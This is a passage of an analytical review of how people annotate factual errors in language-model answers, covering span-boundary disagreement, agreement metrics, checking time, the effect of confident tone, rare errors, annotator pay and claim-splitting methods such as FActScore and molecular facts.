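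The software's IoU of 0.57 shows only that it reproduced the majority's marks better than the human markers did, though the team calls this "better-than-human accuracy". Part of that skill is learning how the official annotators draw boundaries. GPT-4o's score on the English test answers rose from 0.55 to 0.61 when the team automatically tuned its instructions against the official labels. The human markers had no such tuning. The team suggests that they may have followed different guidelines from the official annotators, and that they lacked the exact reference texts. Different guidelines would shift the boundaries, and lacking the texts could also change which statements the markers considered false.

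A low IoU can badly misrepresent how well a system detects errors, as another of the team's systems shows. It split each answer into individual facts and checked them against a knowledge graph, a structured record of entities and the relations between them. It then used a model to find the words in the answer that expressed each false fact. On inspection, the team found that the system identified false facts reasonably well but was extremely unreliable at locating them in the text. Its IoU in English was between 0.20 and 0.23, less than half that of the team's better methods.

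Mu-SHROOM's majority labels can also be odd. In the Chinese data, Liu and colleagues found an answer about the director Andrei Konchalovsky in which the official label covers the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". Konchalovsky is a producer, so the word wasn't wrong. Huang and colleagues responded to this sort of inconsistency with a different measure, MaxIoU, which compares a system's marks with those of the annotator they most resemble. A system therefore gets credit for matching one person's reading of the error. In the Curie example, a system that marked only "Chemistry" would score 1.

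Neither competition separates errors that an annotator missed from errors that annotators marked with different boundaries. The *MisSpans* dataset, by Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026), comes closest. It contains 280 fake news stories, each paired with a real report on a similar subject. Two annotators read the fake stories sentence by sentence and marked the shortest spans that differed from the real report. They had to treat the report as the only source of truth, so the task tests faithfulness, where errors are easier to notice.

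The researchers calculated agreement in two ways. Under relaxed matching, two marks agree if they overlap at all. Exact matching also takes the boundaries into account:

| Stories compared | Relaxed F1 | Exact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 stories, at the end of the training rounds | 0.854 | 0.755 |
| 30 random stories from the final dataset | 0.846 | 0.703 |

Agreement between annotators falls by 10 to 14 percentage points when the score takes the boundaries of their marks into account. The effect is probably larger than this, because "exact" matching still gives partial credit for marks that overlap. In the paper's illustration, one annotator marks "cause serious long term" and the other marks "long term side effects". The method splits this text into three pieces, and the annotators share only "long term", which gives an F1 of 0.5. If the marks had to be identical, the score would be 0.

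Agreement on the random stories would also have been lower if the researchers hadn't first resolved the hardest type of dispute, whether to mark one long span or several short ones. A fake story about Bruno Fernandes de Souza, a Brazilian goalkeeper who returned to football after serving time for murder, claimed that his "multitudes of supporters are happy to see him vindicated at last". One annotator marked all eleven words as an invention, because the real report never mentions his supporters. The other marked only "multitudes of supporters" and "vindicated", because the report describes angry fans and a convicted man. Both annotators marked four of the eleven words, which gives an IoU of 0.36.

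The researchers thought both readings were defensible and adopted the shorter marks, which fit their aim of showing how fake news distorts real reports. A project with a different aim could reasonably choose the longer ones. The two annotators had already spent several rounds marking the same stories, discussing their differences and revising the guidelines, so more training might not have prevented the dispute.

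### When boundaries do agree

Agreement is much higher in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 4,000 Arabic questions and model answers. An expert in each subject marked the errors, and a trained research assistant then reviewed them. The character-level F1 score between expert and reviewer was 0.88, and the character-level IoU was 0.83. For comparison, the Santa Cruz team's average IoU with the official Mu-SHROOM labels was 0.43.

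One likely reason is that the experts had settled the correction in advance. They wrote the questions, verified a reference answer for each, and revised or dropped any question with several defensible answers. In one item, the question is which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model names the right chapter but gives the verses as 18 and 29, while the reference answer has 18 and 77, so the obvious thing to mark is "29". A reference answer would also leave annotators little to disagree about in the Curie example.

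The answers are also short and fairly simple. Those with errors average 36 words, and 78% of them contain only one marked error, so there is less chance for one error to lead to another. Annotators followed a "minimal but complete" rule and had instructions for awkward cases. For example, they marked only the supporting evidence if it was wrong but the main answer was right, and they marked the whole response if all of it was nonsense.

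The review procedure probably also raised the agreement score of 0.88 above what two people would reach working separately. The reviewers checked records in which the expert had already marked the errors, so the two differed only when the reviewer objected. The translation study by Riley and colleagues showed that reviewers sometimes let even fake marks stand.

No experiment has measured how much each of these features contributes. The *MisSpans* annotators also had a reference text and a rule to mark the shortest span, but they worked separately before comparing their marks. Their exact F1 of 0.70 to 0.76 may be closer to what independent annotators can achieve with a reference, although the texts and the scoring differ. A shortest-span rule alone isn't enough to make annotators agree, since SHEEP had one.

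SHEEP provides some evidence that the text itself affects agreement. Besides model answers, it includes 1,600 answers into which human writers put deliberate mistakes. The writers had to use only one type of mistake per answer, make it visible from the image, and keep the rest of the answer coherent. The same annotators agreed more on these answers than on the models' own, both about whether there was an error and about which words it covered. Some of the improvement may come from the deliberate mistakes being easier to notice, but the result fits the idea that people can locate an isolated error fairly consistently and have trouble with the tangled ones that models produce.

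### Asking for a correction or a description

If the location of an error depends on the correction, annotators could supply the correction instead of just marking words. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM. Forty participants rewrote the answers to make them accurate while changing as little as possible, and word-processing software tracked their edits. Four participants rewrote each answer, two using Google to check facts and two using GPT-4o. The researchers treated any text a participant deleted as marked.

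Average agreement on each token was 0.756 for rewriting, against 0.462 for the original span marking. The researchers credit rewriting with keeping people focused, but the rewriters were also different people with better search tools than the original annotators, who had used Wikipedia. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and the rewriters deleted a lot of text, which makes it easier to agree by accident. The lower figure is a little suspicious, since people who marked tokens by flipping coins would average 0.5. Rewriting may well improve agreement, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

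Annotators A and B would still disagree about Curie if they rewrote the sentence. One would write about 1903 and the other about 1911. But anyone comparing the two rewrites could see that both annotators had understood the error, which can't be seen from their original marks.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues argue that spans cannot express every error. In their example news text, police investigate the company Philips after it sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and then allow it to continue operating. A summary of the text has three errors: it calls the sales a record, names Amazon as the company under investigation, and says the company was "ordered by the police to cease operations".

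For the first error, an annotator could mark "record", "record number" or "record number of sales". For the third, marking the full phrase could suggest that someone other than the police gave the order. Splitting the summary into atomic claims doesn't solve the problem, because if an annotator labels "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" as false, a reader can't tell whether the company, the authority or the order is wrong.

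The researchers propose that annotators describe each error in a sentence instead of marking words, as in "The summary refers to Amazon, but the text says it was Philips being investigated." To test models in this format, they built a benchmark called FINAL from 1,405 news texts and summaries. Human experts wrote or approved a list of error descriptions for each summary, and the models had to produce their own lists. GPT-4o served as an LLM judge (a model prompted to assess another model's output) and matched the descriptions that referred to the same error. Measured against human annotators' matches, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.92.

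Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models tested, with an F1 of 0.67, and the other three scored between 0.57 and 0.59. All four date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The judge compared meanings rather than character positions, so differences in span boundaries can't explain the low scores. The models overlooked some errors, often details that were true but absent from the source, and reported others that weren't there, often because the summary had merely left information out.

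The benchmark doesn't show that people would agree more on descriptions than on spans. The researchers did the annotation themselves, usually with one person per summary. They measured a kappa of 0.73 on 150 examples, but there they were reviewing errors that a model had suggested, not writing descriptions from scratch. They also excluded 64 summaries that were almost entirely invented, because listing individual errors in them made no sense.

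Descriptions would at least make the Curie disagreement easy to diagnose. Annotator A might write that the 1903 prize was in physics, and annotator B that Curie won the chemistry prize alone in 1911. A judge would still have to decide whether these count as the same error. To use the descriptions in a training method that penalises particular words, someone would also have to translate them back into positions in the text. Huang and colleagues' knowledge-graph system failed at this step.

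## What makes a false statement hard to notice?

Annotators have to notice an error before they can disagree about where it lies, and they miss most errors. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the first-pass annotators caught about one error in five. Annotators may miss errors because checking facts takes a long time, some answers sound more reliable than they are, errors may be too rare to keep people alert, instructions are often vague about what counts as an error, and the pay gives them little reason to be thorough. Experiments have tested the effect of an answer's style, but the evidence for the other causes is mostly indirect.

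### The time it takes to check

Nothing about the false sentence in the gas answer suggests that it needs checking. Someone who doesn't already know the facts would have to check every claim to be sure of catching every error.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators each judged 1,952 claims from chatbot answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free. The 5,856 judgments took 294 hours, or about three minutes each. At that rate, one person would need about an hour to check an answer with 20 claims.

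That hour doesn't include the time needed to find sources, because the researchers had already run a web search for each claim and given the annotators up to ten pages from approved sites. But the annotators also had to label how important each claim was and copy out the passage they relied on, which someone who only marked errors could skip. Even with these pages, the annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims.

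Starting from scratch takes much longer. For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), researchers first tried to do everything by hand, from splitting answers into claims to entering the verdicts. One fully focused person needed more than four hours to check a 400-word answer of about 20 sentences, and finding evidence was the slowest part. With software to prepare the claims and search results, answers averaging about three sentences still took 15 to 30 minutes each. If each sentence contains two claims, 20 claims would take 45 to 90 minutes, in line with Niwa and colleagues' figure.

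The freelancers who worked on *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took far less time, labelling paragraphs averaging 21 facts in three to five minutes, or 9 to 14 seconds per fact. That may be enough if one reference page covers the whole paragraph, but not if each fact needs its own search.

Annotators who work for AI companies seem to get much less than an hour. *The Guardian* interviewed a rater of Google's Gemini models whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, according to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. At three minutes per claim, 15 minutes is enough to check five claims, with no time left for reading.

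In its guidelines for Bard, an earlier chatbot, Google told raters to judge some answers "based on your current knowledge or quick web search" and said they didn't need to do a rigorous fact check, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one training example, raters had to assess Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

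Annotators in academic studies can be just as hurried. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check two answers for up to ten kinds of error, including false statements. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, so checking a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Annotators on such schedules can't check most claims, so they have to rely on what they already know and on whether a statement sounds right. More time would probably help, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving one group of annotators 15 minutes and another an hour, then counting the errors each group found. The closest experimental evidence comes from Nahar and colleagues, whose participants rated false answers as less accurate when they had search results.

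### Confident and friendly answers

If annotators judge an answer by how it sounds, a confident tone should hide errors. Hosking and colleagues tested this by having language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions in different tones. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They used other hidden instructions to tell the models to write in short words suitable for a child or in an expert's technical language.

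One group of crowdworkers marked which kinds of error each of the 1,500 answers contained, another rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

An instruction about tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which were much more common when the model was told to be cautious.

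| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported too few errors in every style. If the 300 answers were typical of the rest, the crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the faulty answers written without a style instruction, 9% of the faulty assertive answers and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These limits assume that every flag was correct.

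The crowdworkers also flagged cautious answers most often and assertive answers least often, although by the researchers' count the assertive answers were about twice as likely to contain an error. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. Complex language did not mislead people in the same way, since the crowdworkers flagged simple and complex answers at similar rates and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones.

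The exact figures are uncertain. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 answers at most, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures combine several people's votes, so an error that only one of them noticed would usually be left out.

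A bigger problem is that the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the errors in the cautious answers may have been easier to spot regardless of tone. A cleaner test would keep the false statement the same and change only the words around it. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is large, and tone probably contributed to it.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation either, because the crowdworkers also missed problems they could have seen just by reading the request and the answer. They found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. They also missed most of the assertive answers that misrepresented something in the user's request, marking 2.6% where the researchers marked 19.3%.

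An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone might affect these judgments. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression of an answer and then find errors to match. If so, people would report fewer errors in an assertive answer if it makes a good first impression.

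A chatty tone may also make people more trusting. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State University. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a list, and the chatbot replied with false information in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. People found the information more credible when the style was highly conversational, even if the information was as absurd as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

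All the participants received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting in general. The participants were also ordinary users rating credibility, and annotators whose job is to look for errors may be less influenced by the style.

Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to check the reply. A small warning icon did not reduce trust, but people who clicked a button to verify the information trusted the chatbot less. Nearly half of those who had the option used it. Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

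Annotators' overall impressions matter even more when they record only an overall score. For their earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts, most from four language models and the rest from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

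The researchers conclude that preference scores under-represent factuality. They are probably right, but the regression may exaggerate the problem because it relied on crowdworkers' error labels. If those workers missed most factual errors, the regression treated many inaccurate answers as accurate. Some people rating quality may have noticed the missed errors and given those answers lower scores, which would make the penalty for a factual error look smaller than it was.

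In the second experiment, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that people reward confidence. But answers written under the assertive instruction got slightly higher ratings than ordinary answers, and cautious ones got the lowest.

Training on such ratings could therefore make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF. Its answers were more assertive than those of other models with the same quality rating. The contrast was clearest with Command 52B, which Cohere had trained on preference scores without having the model generate new answers for scoring during training. These models differ in many other ways, including size, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. A proper test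 would train the same starting model both ways.

### Rare errors

Annotators may also miss errors because they rarely encounter them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and the best evidence for it comes from visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, even though the targets were no harder to see. Later work suggests that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

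It is less clear how rarity affects people's judgments of text. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock reported in 2018 that people handling email were worse at spotting malicious messages when these were very rare. But in the same year David Levari and colleagues found that when people judged whether research proposals were ethical, they rejected more borderline proposals as clearly unethical ones became rarer. An annotator who rarely sees a serious error could likewise become fussier about small ones.

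Neither study involved checking facts, and no published experiment seems to vary how often an AI system's answers are false and measure how many errors annotators catch. Comparing existing studies doesn't help much, because they differ in their texts, readers and tasks as well as in how common the errors are. A direct test would mix the same false statements into sets with many errors and sets with few.

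Whether rarity makes false claims harder to notice matters more as models improve. Among the claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could settle, 21% were false. The answers came mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the questions covered subjects where misinformation had already spread, so current models probably do better on ordinary questions. If checking text resembles visual search, rarity would make false claims modestly harder to notice at 21% and much harder at 1%.

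Rare errors also take longer to find, even for someone whose attention never slips. At three minutes per claim, an annotator who checks everything finds a false claim about every 14 minutes if 21% of claims are false, but only every five hours if 1% are.

### Vague definitions

Some apparent misses are disagreements about what counts as an error. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Faithfulness to a source text was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers compared the output with outside knowledge, and eleven didn't make clear what annotators should check it against. Five didn't define hallucination.

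The papers were also generally vague about whether a statement had to contradict the evidence or merely lack support. Although 46 of the evaluations described some guidelines, only 25 included instructions to annotators and six gave examples. Annotators may have seen more than the papers reported. It is hard to tell how much this confused them, because 27 papers did not report how well annotators agreed. Only two reported low agreement, and the survey suggests that researchers may have left out poor results.

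The number of errors an annotator marks can depend heavily on whether they mark only contradicted claims or all unsupported ones. In Niwa and colleagues' data, the pages that annotators read contradicted 13% of the claims and neither supported nor contradicted another 29%. An annotator who marked only contradicted claims would mark 13% of all claims, while one who marked every unsupported claim would mark 42%. If the second annotator's marks were the reference, the first would appear to have missed more than two-thirds of the errors without having overlooked anything.

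Even a careful definition needs rules for awkward cases. Niwa and colleagues' guidelines give the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency had made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. Few web pages report that an agency hasn't announced something. The researchers told annotators to count such a claim as supported if none of the supplied pages mentioned an announcement. Without that rule, an annotator could reasonably have left it undecided.

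Experimental evidence on how instructions affect people's judgments is weak. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings tracked errors more closely when raters had just checked the answer for a list of errors. They attribute this to priming, but the same raters had also supplied the error labels, which would strengthen the correlation even without priming. Valjakka and colleagues varied the definition directly and saw large changes in what some judges flagged, but their judges were AI models. An equivalent experiment with people would be fairly easy to run.

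### Pay and motivation

Annotators who are paid a flat fee per task earn less per hour if they check facts. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check for inaccuracies using Google or Wikipedia, but a worker who spent an extra three minutes verifying one claim would have earned about £6 an hour for that pair of answers instead of about £13. By comparison, Niwa and colleagues paid an annotation company about $2.50 for each annotator's judgment of a claim, or about $50 for one person to check a 20-claim answer.

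Ordinary attention checks don't catch people who skip looking things up. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They were evidently reading the answers, but they may not have been looking anything up.

Some annotators use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for this. On some projects, their work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. According to an internal document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that it is pretty much the only thing that gets someone removed quickly. Another admitted to using it, saying that they needed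 "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

The contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They must not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or tell a worker what made them suspicious. Mercor, a company that hires some of the contractors, told Cox that it bans language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

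Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

These accounts come from four anonymous contractors, so they show that such things happen but not how often. They also concern ratings in general, and nobody has measured how these practices affect the marking of factual errors. Random choices would make the labels noisier. Secret AI use could even improve them, since GPT-5 caught far more errors than Cecil and Freedman's annotators did. But the developer would be paying for human judgments and getting a model's, and two raters who consulted the same model would tend to agree even when the model was wrong.

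## Does judging smaller units make annotators more reliable?

A person or a program can split the answer into sentences or claims beforehand, so that annotators all use the same boundaries and only have to give a verdict on each unit. For the gas answer, everyone would judge "The third most is carbon dioxide" as a whole, without deciding how many of its words to mark. Fixed units might also help annotators notice errors, since they can't skim past a sentence they have to judge. But they would still have to find out for themselves which gas comes third.

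### Clauses and sentences

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) recommended that annotators judge smaller units when checking whether long summaries are faithful to their source. In 37 of the 44 papers they found with human evaluations of long summaries, annotators instead judged the whole summary at once.

The researchers compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Each summary had three ratings of the whole text and three sets of clause-by-clause judgments. An annotator's clause-based score was the share of clauses they accepted. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators (a measure of how widely their scores spread) averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores.

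Part of this improvement comes from averaging many small judgments into each score, which can cancel out differences between annotators. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses. One annotator rejects clauses 3 and 7, and another rejects clauses 12 and 15. Both give the summary a score of 90, so the spread is zero, although they don't agree on a single error. The result shows that annotators agree better about how faithful a summary is, which is useful for ranking models, but it is weak evidence of whether they agree on where the errors are.

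Krishna and colleagues also tested accuracy by planting errors in 50 clauses, changing a name or reversing the meaning, and mixing them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators classified 93% of the clauses correctly, typically taking 41 seconds per clause. That is far better than most results for people searching whole texts, but half the clauses were false and the source was on the screen. Nobody searched whole summaries for the same errors, so we can't tell how much the smaller units helped.

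Results for faithfulness may not carry over to factuality either. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two reviewers judged 100 answers to public health questions. They agreed reasonably well on faithfulness (kappa of about 0.60). Factual consistency was the hardest quality to judge reliably, and the researchers left it out of their later analysis.

### Six physicians, 300 answers

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested smaller units by having annotators judge whether statements in medical answers were correct. For each of 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, they collected one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. They randomly divided the questions between two groups of three physicians.

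Each physician judged answers in two ways, in alternating blocks. In one, they rated the answer as a whole. In the other, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, which the researchers highlighted one at a time within the full answer. The physicians rated correctness, relevance to the question, and whether the text communicated risks. Agreement changed in different directions:

| Quality judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement when judging sentences |
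|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The researchers got one of the two figures for sentences by comparing the ratings sentence by sentence. They got the other by combining the ratings into a verdict on the whole answer, which they counted as incorrect if any sentence was rated incorrect.

Relevance is hard to judge one sentence at a time. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. A sentence explaining that the drug reduces oil in the skin doesn't directly answer either question, but it helps explain why Accutane isn't an antibiotic. One physician called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because the physician also had to consider the context. To judge whether an answer communicates risks, the physicians also had to notice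 missing information, which highlighting individual sentences doesn't show.

The rise in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks because Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that people agreeing by chance would use every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is always 50%, so Randolph's kappa equals 2 × raw agreement − 1. For the two invented annotators who agreed on 88 of 100 sections but shared only two flags, it is 0.76, compared with 0.18 for Cohen's kappa.

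This matters because the physicians rarely called anything incorrect. Across the three sources of answers, the average correctness score was about 0.88 out of 1 for whole answers and 0.97 for sentences. If those scores are roughly the shares of favourable judgments, two physicians judging at random at those rates would agree on 79% of whole answers and 94% of sentences. With two labels, 94% agreement gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88, which is about what the real physicians achieved.

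This calculation is rough, since some of the ratings had three levels, and it doesn't show that the physicians were guessing. But much of the rise in agreement could have come from the physicians marking more of the text correct. Bologna and colleagues report no coefficient that corrects for this, so it is unclear whether the physicians agreed more about which statements were wrong.

Judging sentences also took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. The physicians found it more demanding but less frustrating, and they were about equally confident in both kinds of rating.

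### Checking only some of the sentences

Annotators can save time by judging a random sample of sentences. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six. If the time falls in proportion, judging three sentences would take about as long as rating the answer as a whole.

A correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three sentences are also part of the six. If the sentence ratings were random numbers, this overlap would still produce a correlation of roughly 0.7.

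Krishna and colleagues got a more convincing result with summaries. When annotators judged a random half of the clauses, the summaries ranked in an order close to the one from judging all the clauses. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.78 and 0.89. But the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%, which offset part of the benefit of using clauses.

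Sampling is a sensible way to estimate a model's average accuracy, but a poor way to find particular errors. If an answer has one false sentence, an annotator who checks half the sentences has a 50% chance of looking at it. Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may work badly for summaries with very few errors. They thought this wasn't yet a problem because the models of the time made so many errors, but it is a bigger problem with better models.

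### Splitting a sentence into claims

A sentence can still be too large a unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of sentences in short biographies by an early version of ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. An annotator giving such a sentence one verdict must either reject the true part or accept the false part.

FActScore divides the text into atomic claims, which the paper calls atomic facts even when they are false. The human version works like this:

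1. A language model drafts a list of claims for each sentence.
2. An annotator corrects the list. In the original study, annotators split the model's statements further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
3. A fact-checker compares each statement with English Wikipedia and labels it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total. A model's overall score is the average over all the biographies it agreed to write.

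One sentence in the study says that the singer and actress Ylona Garcia has appeared in various TV shows and names three of them. It produced eight statements:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various TV shows | Supported |
| She was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV programme | Supported |
| She was in *Wansapanataym Presents* | Not supported |
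| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a TV programme | Irrelevant |
| She was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV programme | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight statements are supported, so the sentence scores 50%. The "irrelevant" label is for true details attached to false statements, which caused disagreement over spans. *Maalaala Mo Kaya* may well be a TV programme, but that is irrelevant to Garcia's biography if she wasn't in it.

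Fact-checkers agreed well on these labels. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96% of statements from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search. Chance explains much less of this agreement than it does for the physicians, because errors were common. Kappa is about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for Perplexity, calculated using the share of each label in the full dataset.

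The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific, objective statements, and the fact-checkers had to consult only one source. Even so, only about a fifth of the disagreements they examined were plain mistakes. Most of the others were about what counts as support for a statement. For example, Chadwick Boseman, an actor, had produced one music video, and the fact-checkers disagreed about whether that made "Chadwick Boseman was a producer" true. Splitting the statement into smaller parts wouldn't settle that disagreement.

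FActScore also gives every statement equal weight, as does the later open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025). An invented TV appearance therefore lowers the score as much as a dangerous error in a drug dose would.

### When a claim loses its context

Splitting a sentence can make its error disappear. The false sentence about Marie Curie could become three statements: she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, she won a Nobel Prize in 1903, and she won a Nobel Prize with her husband Pierre. All three are true, so the sentence would get a perfect score.

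*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) describes a similar problem with names. In its example, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal that a different Ann Jansson won at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. An annotator who sees only "Ann Jansson won a medal" could find good evidence for the claim and accept it.

One proposal is to replace atomic facts with "molecular" ones, which include just enough context to be clear. A language model first checks whether the name in a claim could refer to several people and, if so, what would distinguish them, such as a profession. It then adds that detail, turning "Ann Jansson" into "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

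To test this, Gunjal and Durrett had software check 726 claims from biographies of people who share their names with others. The software reached the right verdict using the right person's page for 69% of atomic claims and 75% of molecular claims. The improvement was larger for unsupported claims, from 22% to 39%, but the software still missed most of them. The experiment doesn't measure how much the added context would help people, though a person using a search engine could easily confuse the two Janssons too.

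Added context can also make it harder to say which part of a claim is wrong. In another of the researchers' examples, "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The *compilation* album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018." If the date is right but the album isn't a compilation, the claim is now false for a reason unrelated to the date. When the researchers tested two simpler ways of adding context, between 1.7% and 9.6% of the rewritten claims contained unnecessary information that could cause this problem. At those rates, a biography with 35 claims would contain about 0.6 to 3.4 such claims on average.

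Molecular facts don't reliably avoid either problem. The researchers inspected 25 of them and found that 13 were clear and concise, 6 contained unnecessary information and 6 were still ambiguous.

Some sentences are ambiguous even in context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies advanced in both fields, or that each advanced in one. The paper's tool, Claimify, looks for an interpretation that most readers would agree on and skips the whole sentence if it can't find one.

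The claims Claimify extracts are nearly always faithful to the answer. A language model classified 99% of them as following from the original sentence and its context, compared with 89% to 99% for the other tools. But the claims included only about 88% of the checkable details in the answers. If an error is among the remaining 12%, even a perfect annotator will miss it, because it isn't in the list of claims to check.

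Splitting also has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists". More pieces like this would raise an answer's score without making the answer more accurate. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which different methods produced an average of between 20 and 33 claims per biography, so scores from different methods aren't directly comparable.

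### Finding the false part of a claim

Rejecting a claim may not show which part of it is wrong, even when the claim is short and clear. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, January 2026) gives the example of a news summary about a man who "died of measles". According to the source article, he had measles when he died, but the cause of death was unknown. Rejecting the claim "The man died of measles" doesn't show whether the problem is the death or the disease.

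Their method, QASemConsistency, uses software to turn each sentence into short questions and answers about who did what, when and how. The measles claim becomes two pairs:

- Who died? A man. (Supported)
- How did someone die? From measles. (Not supported)

Each answer is a phrase from the original text, so rejecting a pair also identifies the words involved. This extra detail is often useful because, for 27% of the verbs and event nouns in the data, the source supported some of the pairs but not others.

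Three trained crowdworkers judged each of about 3,100 pairs. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.72 for news summaries, 0.78 for biographies and 0.67 for answers from AI search engines. This measure corrects for how often the workers used each label, so it avoids the problem with Randolph's kappa. The summaries came from an earlier dataset, CLIFF, whose annotators had marked individual words and reached a kappa of only 0.35. Training probably explains some of the difference, but using fixed pairs also prevents disagreements about boundaries.

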